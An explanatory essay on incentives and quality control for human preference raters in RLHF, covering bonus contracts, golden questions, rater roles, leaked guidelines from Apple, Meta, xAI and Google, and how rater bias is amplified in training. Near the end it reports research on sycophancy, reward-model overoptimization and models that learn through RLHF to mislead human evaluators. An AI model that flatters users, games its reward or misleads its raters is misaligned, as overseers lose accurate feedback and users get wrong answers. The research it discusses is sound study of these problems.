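A developer that wants raters to be more careful can check some of their work and pay them according to the result. The simplest way is a bonus contract, which pays every rater a base amount and adds a bonus for those who pass a test.

Suppose the test mixes 20 golden questions in with ordinary tasks, and a rater must get at least 17 right to pass. A fully careful rater, who gets each question right 95% of the time, passes about 98% of the time. In the coin-flip model, a rater with half care gets each question right 72.5% of the time and passes only about 16% of the time. The test separates these two raters well, but raters can also choose any level of care in between. The table shows the chances of passing at those levels, both for this test and for a longer one with the same pass mark of 85%.

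| Share of tasks judged with care | Chance of passing: 17 of 20 | Chance of passing: 68 of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | More than 99% |
| 90% | 88% | 96% |
| 80% | 70% | 67% |
| 50% | 16% | Less than 1% |

With 20 questions, going from 90% care to full care raises the chance of passing by about ten percentage points. If the bonus is $20, that extra care is worth $2 to the rater. It may also be the most tiring care, and both papers assume that effort becomes harder to supply as quality rises. With 80 questions, the same step is worth less than $1, because a rater at 90% nearly always passes anyway. The longer test catches almost every half-careful rater, but it also lets a nearly careful one relax with little risk of losing the bonus. The developer can raise the pass mark, but then some raters who judged everything carefully will miss the bonus through bad luck.

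Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much worse off the developer is when it has to rely on n checked labels than when it sees θ directly and pays for exactly the level of care it wants. Under the best bonus contract, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) as n grows. If raters didn't adjust their effort to the test, the chance of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially, which is much faster.

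The other arrangement is a linear contract, under which pay rises steadily with the share of checks the rater passes. Its shortfall shrinks as 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the linear shortfall to 25% of its earlier size, and the bonus shortfall to about 44%. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract can improve on the 1/n rate. These rates are for large n, so they don't show which contract is better with 20 checks. An advantage of bonuses, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues, is that the developer can better predict how careful raters will be, because raters who want the bonus have to keep their care near the pass mark.

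### Does luck matter to raters?

The shortfall exists because any test's results depend partly on luck, and people who dislike uncertain income want extra pay for bearing the risk. If raters cared only about their average earnings, a suitable linear contract would match the ideal with a single check, as both papers note. Much of the argument for more checks therefore depends on the assumption that raters dislike risk.

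In *Double or Nothing* (2014), which designs payment schemes around golden questions, Shah and Zhou assume the opposite, that workers maximize their expected pay. Their reason is that someone who does tens or hundreds of tasks a day soon earns close to the average. The assumption is reasonable when each test affects a few cents, but less so when one audit decides whether a rater stays on a project, because a rater who loses the account has no later tasks over which luck can even out. Few raters on public assistance are likely to be indifferent to that risk.

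Shah and Zhou's schemes encourage workers to answer only the questions they feel confident about and to skip the others. This separates judgments from guesses, which look the same when workers must answer every question. Skipping has a drawback for preference labels, because a rater who is only 60% sure still has some information about which answer is better. In its summary project, OpenAI found that its reward model got worse when it left out the choices that raters had marked as uncertain.

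### When raters can spot the checks

An audit measures how carefully raters judge the golden questions, and the developer has to hope that they judge the other tasks as carefully. In a batch of 400 tasks with 20 golden questions, a rater who recognizes all 20 can judge them carefully, flip a coin on the other 380, and pass as often as a colleague who was careful throughout.

Golden questions are sometimes easy to recognize. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that when a large batch contains only a few, workers can work together to identify them and answer only those carefully. A vendor with a small stock of golden questions will also have to reuse them, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag the repeats. Partly for this reason, Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred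 golden questions. A vendor that wants 20 new ones for every batch soon needs hundreds of questions whose answers everyone agrees on.

Workers who spot the checks may not exploit them, though. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that workers who knew which questions were checks spent more time on them but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. This fits the theory poorly, since a rational rater would have saved effort on the others. Perhaps these workers had habits or a sense of duty that the formula for θ leaves out, or seeing the checks reminded them of what the client wanted.

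*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tests golden questions that workers can see are checks. Workers could put more or less effort into the tasks, such as object detection, which involves marking the objects in an image. Combining checks at the start with checks at regular intervals maintained quality significantly better than either did alone. Warnings and bonuses tied to the results improved it further. An experiment Harris published in 2011, which Liu, Cai and colleagues cite, also found that rewarding correct answers to golden questions made workers more accurate.

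Quality checks and bonuses can improve crowdwork, at least when the task has a correct answer. A worker who misses a car in a picture can learn from feedback that it was there. But someone choosing between two letters of condolence can't learn much from being told that the other one was right.

### Only questions with certain answers

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for a golden question. It must look like the ordinary tasks, so that raters treat it the same way, and its answer must be certain. If careful people would split evenly on a pair, nobody can tell from a rater's choice whether that rater was careful.

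They tested their method of choosing golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of answers to the same kind of prompt, many of them requests for help with something harmful, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both golden questions right received half as much again as a bonus. The instructions said that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions.

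For 45 participants, the golden questions were two ordinary pairs of responses on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain of the answer. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. Surveys often use this kind of instruction to catch people who aren't reading.

Among participants given the ordinary-looking golden questions, those who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and those who missed at least one were correct on 81.1%. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 11 percentage points with the ordinary-looking questions and 7 with the instructed ones, or about three-quarters of an answer and half an answer over seven pairs.

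This modestly supports using realistic golden questions to find careful raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues also suggest that such questions may influence how carefully people work, but everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so there was no comparison group without one. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers had picked pairs on which a reward model gave the preferred answer more than a 90% chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how these people would have judged a close call.

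Very clear questions may also be poor at catching people who skim. In the version of the model where θ shrinks the gap between answers, if a careful rater gets a question right 99.99% of the time, a rater taking half as much care still gets it right 99% of the time, and so passes almost any test made up of such questions. On pairs where the careful rater picks the better answer 90% of the time, the less careful one does so 75% of the time. The developer could distinguish the two raters sooner with these less obvious pairs, but would mark careful raters wrong on one question in ten.

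Another difficulty is deciding which answers an audit can treat as certain. Liu, Cai and colleagues propose that a reward model select the pairs it is most confident about and that experts then filter them. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about, although in one of those datasets the preferences came from GPT-4. If the reward model has learned a bias toward confident-sounding answers from earlier raters, the audit may fail new raters who don't share it. The experts have to catch this bias when they filter the questions, because the reward model can't detect it.

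### Paying for what can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Its example is a factory worker who is supposed to produce a high volume of good work. If volume is easy to measure and quality isn't, a piece rate may lead the worker to produce more at the expense of quality. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention toward the part of the job it rewards and away from the rest.

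Holmstrom and Milgrom compare this with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics said teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography students the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Raters do much the same when they tell one another which questions are golden.

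A rater's job has the same structure. The vendor can count finished tasks and correct golden answers. It can't easily measure how hard a rater thought about a comparison on which sensible people disagree, and that thinking takes time away from finishing tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. The best contract can then be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance. The hourly pay on OpenAI's early projects fits this result.

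A fixed wage pays even the person who does nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that employers deal with this by restricting what else people can do at work. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run a personal errand during business hours, because the salesperson loses money on any missed sales, but has more reason to stop a salaried bureaucrat from doing the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom also expect people who work from home to depend more on performance pay. Most raters work from home, and a vendor that pays them by the hour has given up the incentive that would make supervision unnecessary. On this view, vendors record raters' screens because they pay by the hour, and a vendor that stopped recording might well go back to piece rates.

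Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone else with weaker ones. In rating, one person could check links, quotations and arithmetic for a bonus, and another could weigh tone and usefulness for a flat hourly wage. A rater who does everything for a single payment per task will tend to put effort into the parts that a golden question can test at the expense of the others.

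### Learning what the reviewer likes

Where no golden answer exists, vendors can have a person check the rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe expert review as the industry's usual form of quality control, and show why it works badly for preferences. Suppose the rater, when careful, would choose A with probability p, and the reviewer chooses A with probability q. They agree with probability

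P(agree) = 0.5 + 2θ(p - 0.5)(q - 0.5)

Suppose a reviewer and a careful rater would each choose response A over response B 95% of the time. They would agree about 90% of the time, while a rater who flips coins would agree with the reviewer 50% of the time. A few dozen checks would be enough to tell the two raters apart. If the reviewer and the careful rater would each choose A only 60% of the time, they would agree 52% of the time. The reviewer would then have to judge about 6,800 pairs to tell the careful rater from the coin-flipper with a 5% chance of error in either direction.

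Real datasets fall between these extremes. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated the minimum number of checks needed to assess one rater on each of four preference datasets. Three required between 100 and 500 checks because most of their comparisons were close. The fourth had clearer answers and required far fewer. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to redo several hundred of them for a weekly assessment. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labeling, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

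One proposal is to check raters against themselves. The developer shows a rater some of the same pairs twice and counts how often the two labels match. If a careful rater changes their mind on only 1% of pairs, full care gives 99% agreement and half care about 75%, however contested the pairs are. No reviewer is needed, and nobody has to know the right answer. In the proposal's simulations, this usually worked better than expert review, especially where preferences were close. But the check rewards consistency, so it would catch raters who label at random but miss those with a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer answer.

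Simple agreement rates can mislead even on clearer tasks. If 90% of the answers in a batch are safe, a rater who marks every answer safe without reading any will agree with an accurate reviewer 90% of the time. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends measures that correct for chance. One of them, Cohen's kappa, scores this rater zero, because marking everything safe would produce 90% agreement by chance alone.

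When pay depends on agreeing with a reviewer, raters earn the most by predicting what the reviewer will say. Suppose a reviewer picks the more confident of two answers 80% of the time, and a rater who knows the subject would pick the other one 80% of the time because the confident answer contains an error. If the rater reports their own judgment, the two agree 32% of the time. The rater would score higher on the audit by flipping a coin, which would produce 50% agreement, and higher still by always choosing the confident answer, which would produce 80%.

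Something similar may have happened to the former Outlier worker whose reviewer had no background in business. Workers who appealed and were told instead to raise their average had a reason to learn what the reviewers liked.

Reviewers may have quotas too, in which case the arithmetic of the $5 task also applies to them. A reviewer who has to get through 20 tasks in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, although the tasks on Katya's first project took several hours to write. That isn't enough time to redo the work, but it is enough to confirm that the rater wrote enough criteria in the right format and that the explanation sounds sensible. Raters who see which of their tasks come back will get better at passing these checks. If raters can't get a wrong rejection reversed, but the client may send back a bad task that was approved, the reviewer also has little reason to hesitate before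 rejecting.

Raters are sometimes supposed to predict the reviewer's judgment. OpenAI's summary project, for example, trained raters to match the researchers' choices. But rewarding this prediction wastes money when a developer hires a lawyer for her knowledge of leases and a hurried reviewer without that knowledge decides whether she gets paid.

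## Whose judgment do the guidelines express?

Whether raters should give their own opinion or predict someone else's depends on why the developer hired them. Coyne argues that developers rarely state this purpose, and he distinguishes three roles a rater can have. In the extension role, the rater applies the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence role, the rater gives the designers reason to believe something, either about a fact or about a community's opinion. In the authority role, the rater has standing to decide, much as a juror does, and the designers have a reason to follow the decision even if they think it is wrong.

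Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a four-year-old. Answer A gives a dose, while answer B instead tells the parent to call a pharmacist. The table applies Coyne's recommendations for each role to this case.

| Role | Question for the rater | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | What to do when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers do | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Usually take the majority and treat the rest as noise |
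| Evidence about a fact | Is the dose in answer A correct? | People who know about medicines | See how often these raters agree | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about community opinion | Would most parents want a chatbot to give a dose? | A representative group, or people who know its opinions well | Avoid using agreement or the designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | Should the chatbot give doses at all? | A random, representative group | Avoid using agreement or the designers' labels | Start from a majority vote, but consider whether it is fair |

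Under extension, company policy determines the right answer. If the developer doesn't want responses to include doses, B is right. A rater who prefers A because the parent may not reach a pharmacist at three in the morning has made a mistake, and the developer can overrule the rater.

A majority vote on whether the dose is correct helps only when the raters know enough. Three pharmacists who are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, will produce a correct majority about 97% of the time. Three raters who are each right only 40% of the time will produce a correct majority about 35% of the time, which is worse than one of them would do alone.

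Suppose the developer asks ten parents whether they would want a chatbot to give a dose, and six say yes. If the answers are treated as evidence about community opinion, the finding is that 60% said yes. Recording only "yes" would leave out the other four parents' answers, and removing those parents from the pool for disagreeing would make even less sense. If the parents instead had authority, their vote would decide what the chatbot does, and the developer would have to accept the result.

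Coyne doesn't think a single rater can have authority of this kind. He would require a random or representative group, which he compares to a small legislature, and probably the developer's consent to follow it. One objection is that raters answer to the company that set up the process. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. But a rating project lacks the legal protection a government can give an agency, and the developer can end the project by email.

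Coyne recommends treating raters as evidence about whether a medication dose is accurate, arguing that designers know no more about this than raters do. That argument supports asking a pharmacist, but not a rater without medical training, who knows no more than the designers. Whether a chatbot should give doses at all is a different question. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne thinks only extension or authority is appropriate.

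He would therefore collect the two judgments separately instead of combining them in a single preference for A or B. Separate judgments cost more to collect, and someone still has to decide how much each should count, as Coyne acknowledges.

### How the early projects fit these roles

Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2019 experiments, its summary project and InstructGPT as extension, because the researchers wanted raters to judge as the researchers themselves did. He classifies Anthropic's early assistant as evidence, because Anthropic let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

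Coyne also classifies Sparrow under evidence, because its raters reported whether it had broken rules such as the one against financial advice. This seems only half right. Whether Sparrow gave financial advice is more or less a fact, but DeepMind decided that it shouldn't give any. A rater who thought the advice was sound and useful still had to report a violation.

Coyne makes the same distinction about Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model applies written principles to answers. He argues that choosing the principles extends the designers' views, while applying them supplies something closer to evidence. Sparrow's raters applied DeepMind's rules much as the model applies those principles.

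His examples of authority come from proposals for reform. One is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each rater in a dataset separately and lets the person running the system choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. That person can still strongly influence the decision. Another method gives priority to the groups that a model serves worst.

Coyne considers authority and extension incompatible, because a developer can't select raters for agreeing with it and then present their choices as the public's. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers themselves want to get the facts right. Evidence and authority can go together. For example, people accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be correct and because of how the court chose the jurors.

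The early projects had small inconsistencies. Anthropic, for example, wanted its raters' own interpretations but ran a Slack channel where they could discuss hard cases. Coyne thinks this mixed the researchers' judgments into the raters', though he concedes that it may have been necessary.

He is more worried about developers who advertise their raters' independence while keeping control. If such a developer's model tells a parent the wrong dose for a child, the company can point to the experts it trusted, even though it chose them for agreeing with it and corrected them when they didn't.

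### What developers have told their raters

OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that the outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take "harmless" to mean harmless by company policy, by community standards, or in the rater's own opinion. OpenAI's order of priority for these qualities doesn't settle whose idea of harm to use.

Suppose company policy always favors the cautious answer on questions like the one about fever medicine, while raters left to themselves would choose it 40% of the time. If half the raters follow the policy and half follow their own opinion, 70% of the labels will favor caution. The reward model then learns a preference that matches neither the company's policy nor the raters' opinion. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects it partly explains why raters so often disagree.

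Developers have since tried to leave less to raters' judgment. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page manual, dated January 27, 2025, for people who rate a digital assistant's answers. Raters score each answer on following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction, then compare pairs of answers. Apple puts safety above helpfulness. Its categories of harm include encouraging suicide, false medical claims that could hurt people, and anything related to Apple's own brand, company news, people or products. Taken literally, the last category would include an accurate answer about an iPhone fault.

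Apple has also built some of its rules into the rating tool. If a rater has marked an answer as wordy or even slightly harmful, the tool blocks the highest satisfaction score and shows an error. A rater who thinks a wordy answer is still excellent can't give it the highest score without changing the wordiness rating.

But Search Engine Land also found that Apple advises raters to consider which answer they would want if they were the user. This lets raters draw on their own preferences, though the tool has already ruled out some ways of expressing them.

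Meta wrote even longer rules. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries a Reuters report on more than 200 pages of standards for the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's chatbots. In them, Meta prohibited definitive healthcare advice using phrases such as "I recommend". If answer A to the parent begins with those words, it breaks the rule even if the dose is correct. A pediatrician working as a rater would have to mark it the same way as any other rater.

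The same document permitted romantic conversations with children, and it permitted false content as long as the chatbot acknowledged the falsehood. Meta noted in the standards that they didn't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. The standards set a limit on what was acceptable, so a rater comparing two acceptable answers would have needed another basis for choosing.

Political instructions leave a different kind of gap. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, cites a Business Insider investigation of what xAI told the "AI tutors" who rate its chatbot, Grok. xAI told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they didn't. To apply that last instruction, a tutor has to decide whether both sides have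 merit. The warning about woke ideology fairly strongly suggests what xAI was worried about, but it doesn't settle any particular debate.

Outsiders know about many of these rules only because someone leaked them or failed to protect them. Scale AI kept project files for several clients in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which summarizes another Business Insider investigation. Business Insider's reporters reviewed 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Anyone with a link could open the files, and some were editable. The report gives no sign that a stranger changed a developer's instructions, but a rater would have had trouble detecting such a change.

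### When the rules change

In December 2024, Google told raters at GlobalLogic not to skip prompts that required specialized knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays this from a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance. Google had previously told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise in the subject.

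Raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to give the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content. It said their ratings did not directly affect its algorithms but helped it measure in aggregate how well its systems were working. A spokesperson added that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood.

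That defense depends on what Google does with the ratings. Suppose a rater with no medical training sees the answer with the dose. If she scores the layout, leaves accuracy blank, and Google sends the dose to a pharmacist, the arrangement resembles the separate judgments Coyne recommends. If Google combines her scores into one overall rating, a neat layout can raise the rating of an answer that gives the wrong dose. Google did not specify in its statement which of these happens, and neither side offered a measurement of accuracy.

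InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, generally had to skip such tasks. No later change to Google's rule seems to have become public. GlobalLogic raters who follow their managers' advice to ask Gemini about unfamiliar subjects may be passing on Gemini's evaluation of its own answer.

Apple issued three versions of its manual in 18 weeks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to September 23, 2024 and version 3.2 to November 11, and the January version followed. Frequent revision isn't suspicious in itself, since a company should correct mistakes it finds in its instructions.

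Politico claimed that Apple had changed its instructions on diversity programs, vaccines, elections and Donald Trump after Trump won the presidency, and Apple denied the report, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. In the older guidelines, quoted by MobileSyrup (2025), Apple classed intolerance as harmful and said it included "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". In the 2025 version, Apple reportedly asked for greater care with diversity programs, elections and vaccines, and for closer attention to answers about Trump's supporters and about Apple.

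AppleInsider reports that Apple and its subcontractor Transperfect, which employs about 200 people on this work in Barcelona, denied any change of policy. The new wording doesn't prove a political motive, but the motive makes little difference to the raters. A rater who marked an answer as intolerant in 2024 might have had to mark a similar one differently a year later, even though her own opinion hadn't changed. If a developer trains a reward model on labels from both periods, the model learns a mixture of two policies.

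Meta changed its standards because of publicity. It removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, calling them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Global News reports that Meta hadn't revised some other passages Reuters had flagged and declined to provide the updated document. Meta later also restricted its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder. Before Reuters asked, a rater who followed the standards faithfully would have passed answers that Meta soon said it should never have allowed.

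### Who writes the rules above the guidelines?

A developer's guidelines often put a more general policy into practice. At OpenAI, that policy is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. It covers matters such as conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty, personality and style (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI revises it in response to feedback or when it finds cases that need a rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) also presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, so the Spec is a standard for the finished model as well as a source of instructions.

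A rater comparing two answers about fever medicine needs more specific instructions than a general policy can give. Someone has to turn a principle about risky advice into a rule about doses, and a vendor often then has to explain that rule to its raters. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so outsiders can argue with its principles, but they can't check how faithfully the rater guidelines follow those principles without seeing the guidelines too.

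Anthropic's counterpart, a constitution for its Claude models, grew out of Constitutional AI. Coyne argues that an instruction such as "avoid harm" is so general that it contains almost none of the designers' preferences, so the people or systems applying it have to supply the rest. More specific principles contain more of the designers' views. A company that writes a detailed constitution therefore makes decisions it might otherwise have left to raters, whether a person or a language model then applies the document.

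Someone other than the developer can choose the principles. Coyne describes a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they are selected by an outside group that represents the public or has some other claim to legitimacy. A language model then extends that group's judgments instead of the designers'. Another variant starts with raters' choices and has a language model work out which principles would explain them. This lets people inspect what the model has been learning from a set of labels, but it would also turn the raters' shared mistakes into principles.

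Outsiders had a harder time telling who wrote Meta's chatbot standards. Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, approved them. These people could have consulted one another, looked up the law, and thought about a difficult case for a week. A rater with five minutes can do none of this, so a guideline may be based on far more thought than the judgment it replaces. But the passages on children show that approval by the right departments doesn't guarantee careful thought.

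Snoswell argues that every major AI system reflects its maker's worldview, and that the companies differ mainly in how openly they admit it. He gives xAI some credit for publishing Grok's system prompts, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. He also thinks Elon Musk's public statements make it easier to trace Grok's behavior to its owner's beliefs, while people have to guess why other chatbots fail.

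### Consistency and independence

There is a good case for detailed rules. Raters who apply the same definition of harm should agree more often than raters who each use their own, and a developer can correct a bad rule once instead of arguing with thousands of people. The developer is also responsible for the rules it writes, so Reuters could ask Meta about its standards, and Meta had to respond. If thousands of contractors had separately decided what a chatbot could say to a child, no one person would have been responsible for the result. One reason Coyne gives for extension is that it keeps responsibility with the developer. He also thinks developers have a right to decide matters of style, such as whether their chatbot sounds excited or neutral.

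It is also hard to argue that a few contractors should decide moral questions for everyone else just because a vendor hired them. But Coyne makes a similar objection to extension, which leaves the decisions to a few designers. For political controversies he recommends authority, in which a representative group makes decisions that the developer treats as binding. Removing the rules and letting the existing raters use their own judgment would not produce such a group.

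For alignment proposals, a rule is a bigger problem the more of the verdict it decides. Under Meta's ban on "I recommend", a rater who gets three hours instead of five minutes will reach the same verdict, because nothing she learns about the medicine can affect it. Apple's rule that a truthful answer should beat a better-written but misleading one leaves her to find out which answer is truthful, and she could use the three hours for that. The judge in a debate works under rules like Apple's. Better pay, more time and deeper knowledge can improve a rater's verdict only where the guidelines leave it to her judgment.

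Even very long guidelines leave many decisions to raters. Apple has a category called "Maybe Harmful" for answers that require judgment and context. Raters whose team leaders don't answer questions have to settle such cases alone. Suppose a parent asks how much medicine to give a feverish child, and the guidelines don't mention children's medicines. A rater who has cared for a feverish child may choose the answer that gives a dose, while one who used to work in a pharmacy may choose the answer that doesn't, because the parent never mentioned the child's weight. The developer receives the conflicting labels without the raters' reasons.

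## What do hurried or uncertain ratings do to the trained model?

When raters disagree about the fever medicine, the reward model learns only what share of them preferred each answer. Careless or unsure raters change those shares, and the effect on the trained model depends mostly on whether their mistakes favor the same kind of answer.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose that 60% of careful raters prefer the more accurate of two answers. If half of all labels are random, 55% of the labels will still favor the more accurate answer, so the developer can compensate by buying more labels. A 98% chance that the majority favors the more accurate answer takes about 100 labels if every rater is careful and about 400 if half the labels are random.

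Now suppose that nobody flips a coin but everyone is in a hurry, and that haste makes each rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more fluent answer. If the less accurate answer is the fluent one, support for the accurate answer falls to 45%. The majority then favors the accurate answer only 16% of the time with 100 labels and 2% of the time with 400, so the extra labels just make the developer more confident in the wrong order. Developers usually buy a single label per comparison, but a reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons, so the same arithmetic applies to what it learns about fluency in general.

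In practice only some raters will be in a hurry. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula for this case:

P = p₀ + f · δ

p₀ is the share of labels an answer would get under normal conditions, f is the fraction of labels made under conditions that distort judgment, and δ is the size of the distortion. If p₀ is 60% and δ is minus 15 points, the accurate answer falls behind once more than two-thirds of the labels come from hurried raters. Below that fraction, haste only narrows its lead.

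Inter-rater agreement is a poor warning sign because it can rise as the labels get worse. In the example, two careful raters agree 52% of the time. If haste moved everyone by 30 points instead of 15, only 30% would choose the accurate answer, but two raters would agree 58% of the time.

Raters who share a vendor may also make the same mistakes in the same week, for instance after a cut in paid time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average error, but it makes any percentage the developer computes from the labels much less certain. The 0.1 is hypothetical, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters who compare language model answers.

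### How training enlarges an error

Even a 55% majority can matter, because the language model is trained to get a high reward, and a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in what it writes.

With a fixed reward model and the usual penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model, the ideal result of training has a simple form:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r_A - r_B) / β)

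The table applies this to the three sets of labels above, assuming that the original model was equally likely to write either answer and that the reward model fits the labels exactly.

| Labels | Share favoring the accurate answer | Reward gap | Trained model writes the accurate answer, β = 1 | Trained model writes the accurate answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
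| Half coin flips | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| Everyone shifted by haste | 45% | -0.20 | 45% | 12% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' split when β is 1, but when β is 0.1 it strongly favors whichever answer a narrow majority preferred. At that lower value, the coin flips barely matter, because the model still writes the accurate answer 88% of the time. With the shared error, the model writes the less accurate answer 88% of the time, even though the raters were nearly evenly divided.

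Even a small shift in ratings can noticeably change what a model writes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving an even split to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With β at 0.1, that raises the odds of the favored answer by a factor of about 3.3, so a model that wrote it half the time would write it 77% of the time. These figures assume ideal training and only two possible answers, but real training usually stops short of the ideal, and a real model chooses among a vast number of answers.

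A shared error also spreads to new prompts. If raters keep preferring fluent answers to tax and travel questions, the reward model may come to reward fluency on every topic. The language model can then write answers more fluent than any the raters compared, and the reward model's scores are least reliable for such answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues that used a larger reward model as the standard of quality. A model's score from the smaller reward model it trained on kept rising after its score from the larger one had begun to fall.

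Not every bias grows in this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes models that tell users what they want to hear. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize the result, training strengthens this tendency when the original model's answers that agree with the user tend to earn higher reward than its other answers. If the agreeable answers also contain mistakes that raters notice and penalize, their average reward could fall below that of answers that disagree, and training would then discourage agreement. So a developer needs to know whether a bias exists and how it relates to everything else that raters reward.

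### Confident answers with factual errors

The fluent answer above is invented, but Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured something similar with confident answers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models answer how-to questions, write product descriptions and summarize news articles. Each model wrote some answers with no special instruction, some after being told to sound authoritative and persuasive, and some after being told to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers from Prolific, who couldn't see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

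| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate of the three groups, but the researchers rated them the least accurate. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgments could learn to reward an authoritative tone, even if its developer wanted accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their own ratings aren't a perfect standard, and the cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and claimed less.

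Raters can pay attention and agree with one another while missing most of the errors, so the usual quality checks would not have caused much concern. In a related experiment with the same kind of crowdworkers, Hosking and colleagues planted answers that belonged to a different prompt, and workers correctly rated these lower more than 97% of the time. The workers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, which the researchers call good.

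The planted answers also showed that one judgment can affect another. An answer about the wrong product can be true, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked the planted answers as less factual. The researchers suspect that people's quick overall impressions influence their answers to specific questions. This is a problem for Coyne's suggestion that developers collect separate judgments, because raters may base both answers on the same overall impression.

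Hosking and colleagues' experiment can't show how much of this is due to haste and how much to a general human tendency to believe people who sound sure of themselves, because every worker had the same pay arrangement and instructions. The workers did have a reason to hurry, since they were paid 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for errors. The median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which is better than many raters get but implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time, the worker had to check both answers for seven kinds of error, and the instructions asked workers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia.

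The evidence that the bias gets into trained models is weaker. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the answers in the experiment. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, since the models differed in much more than their use of human feedback.

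### The same raters before and after training

A stronger test is to train a model on flawed judgments and see whether people then make more mistakes about its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tried this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

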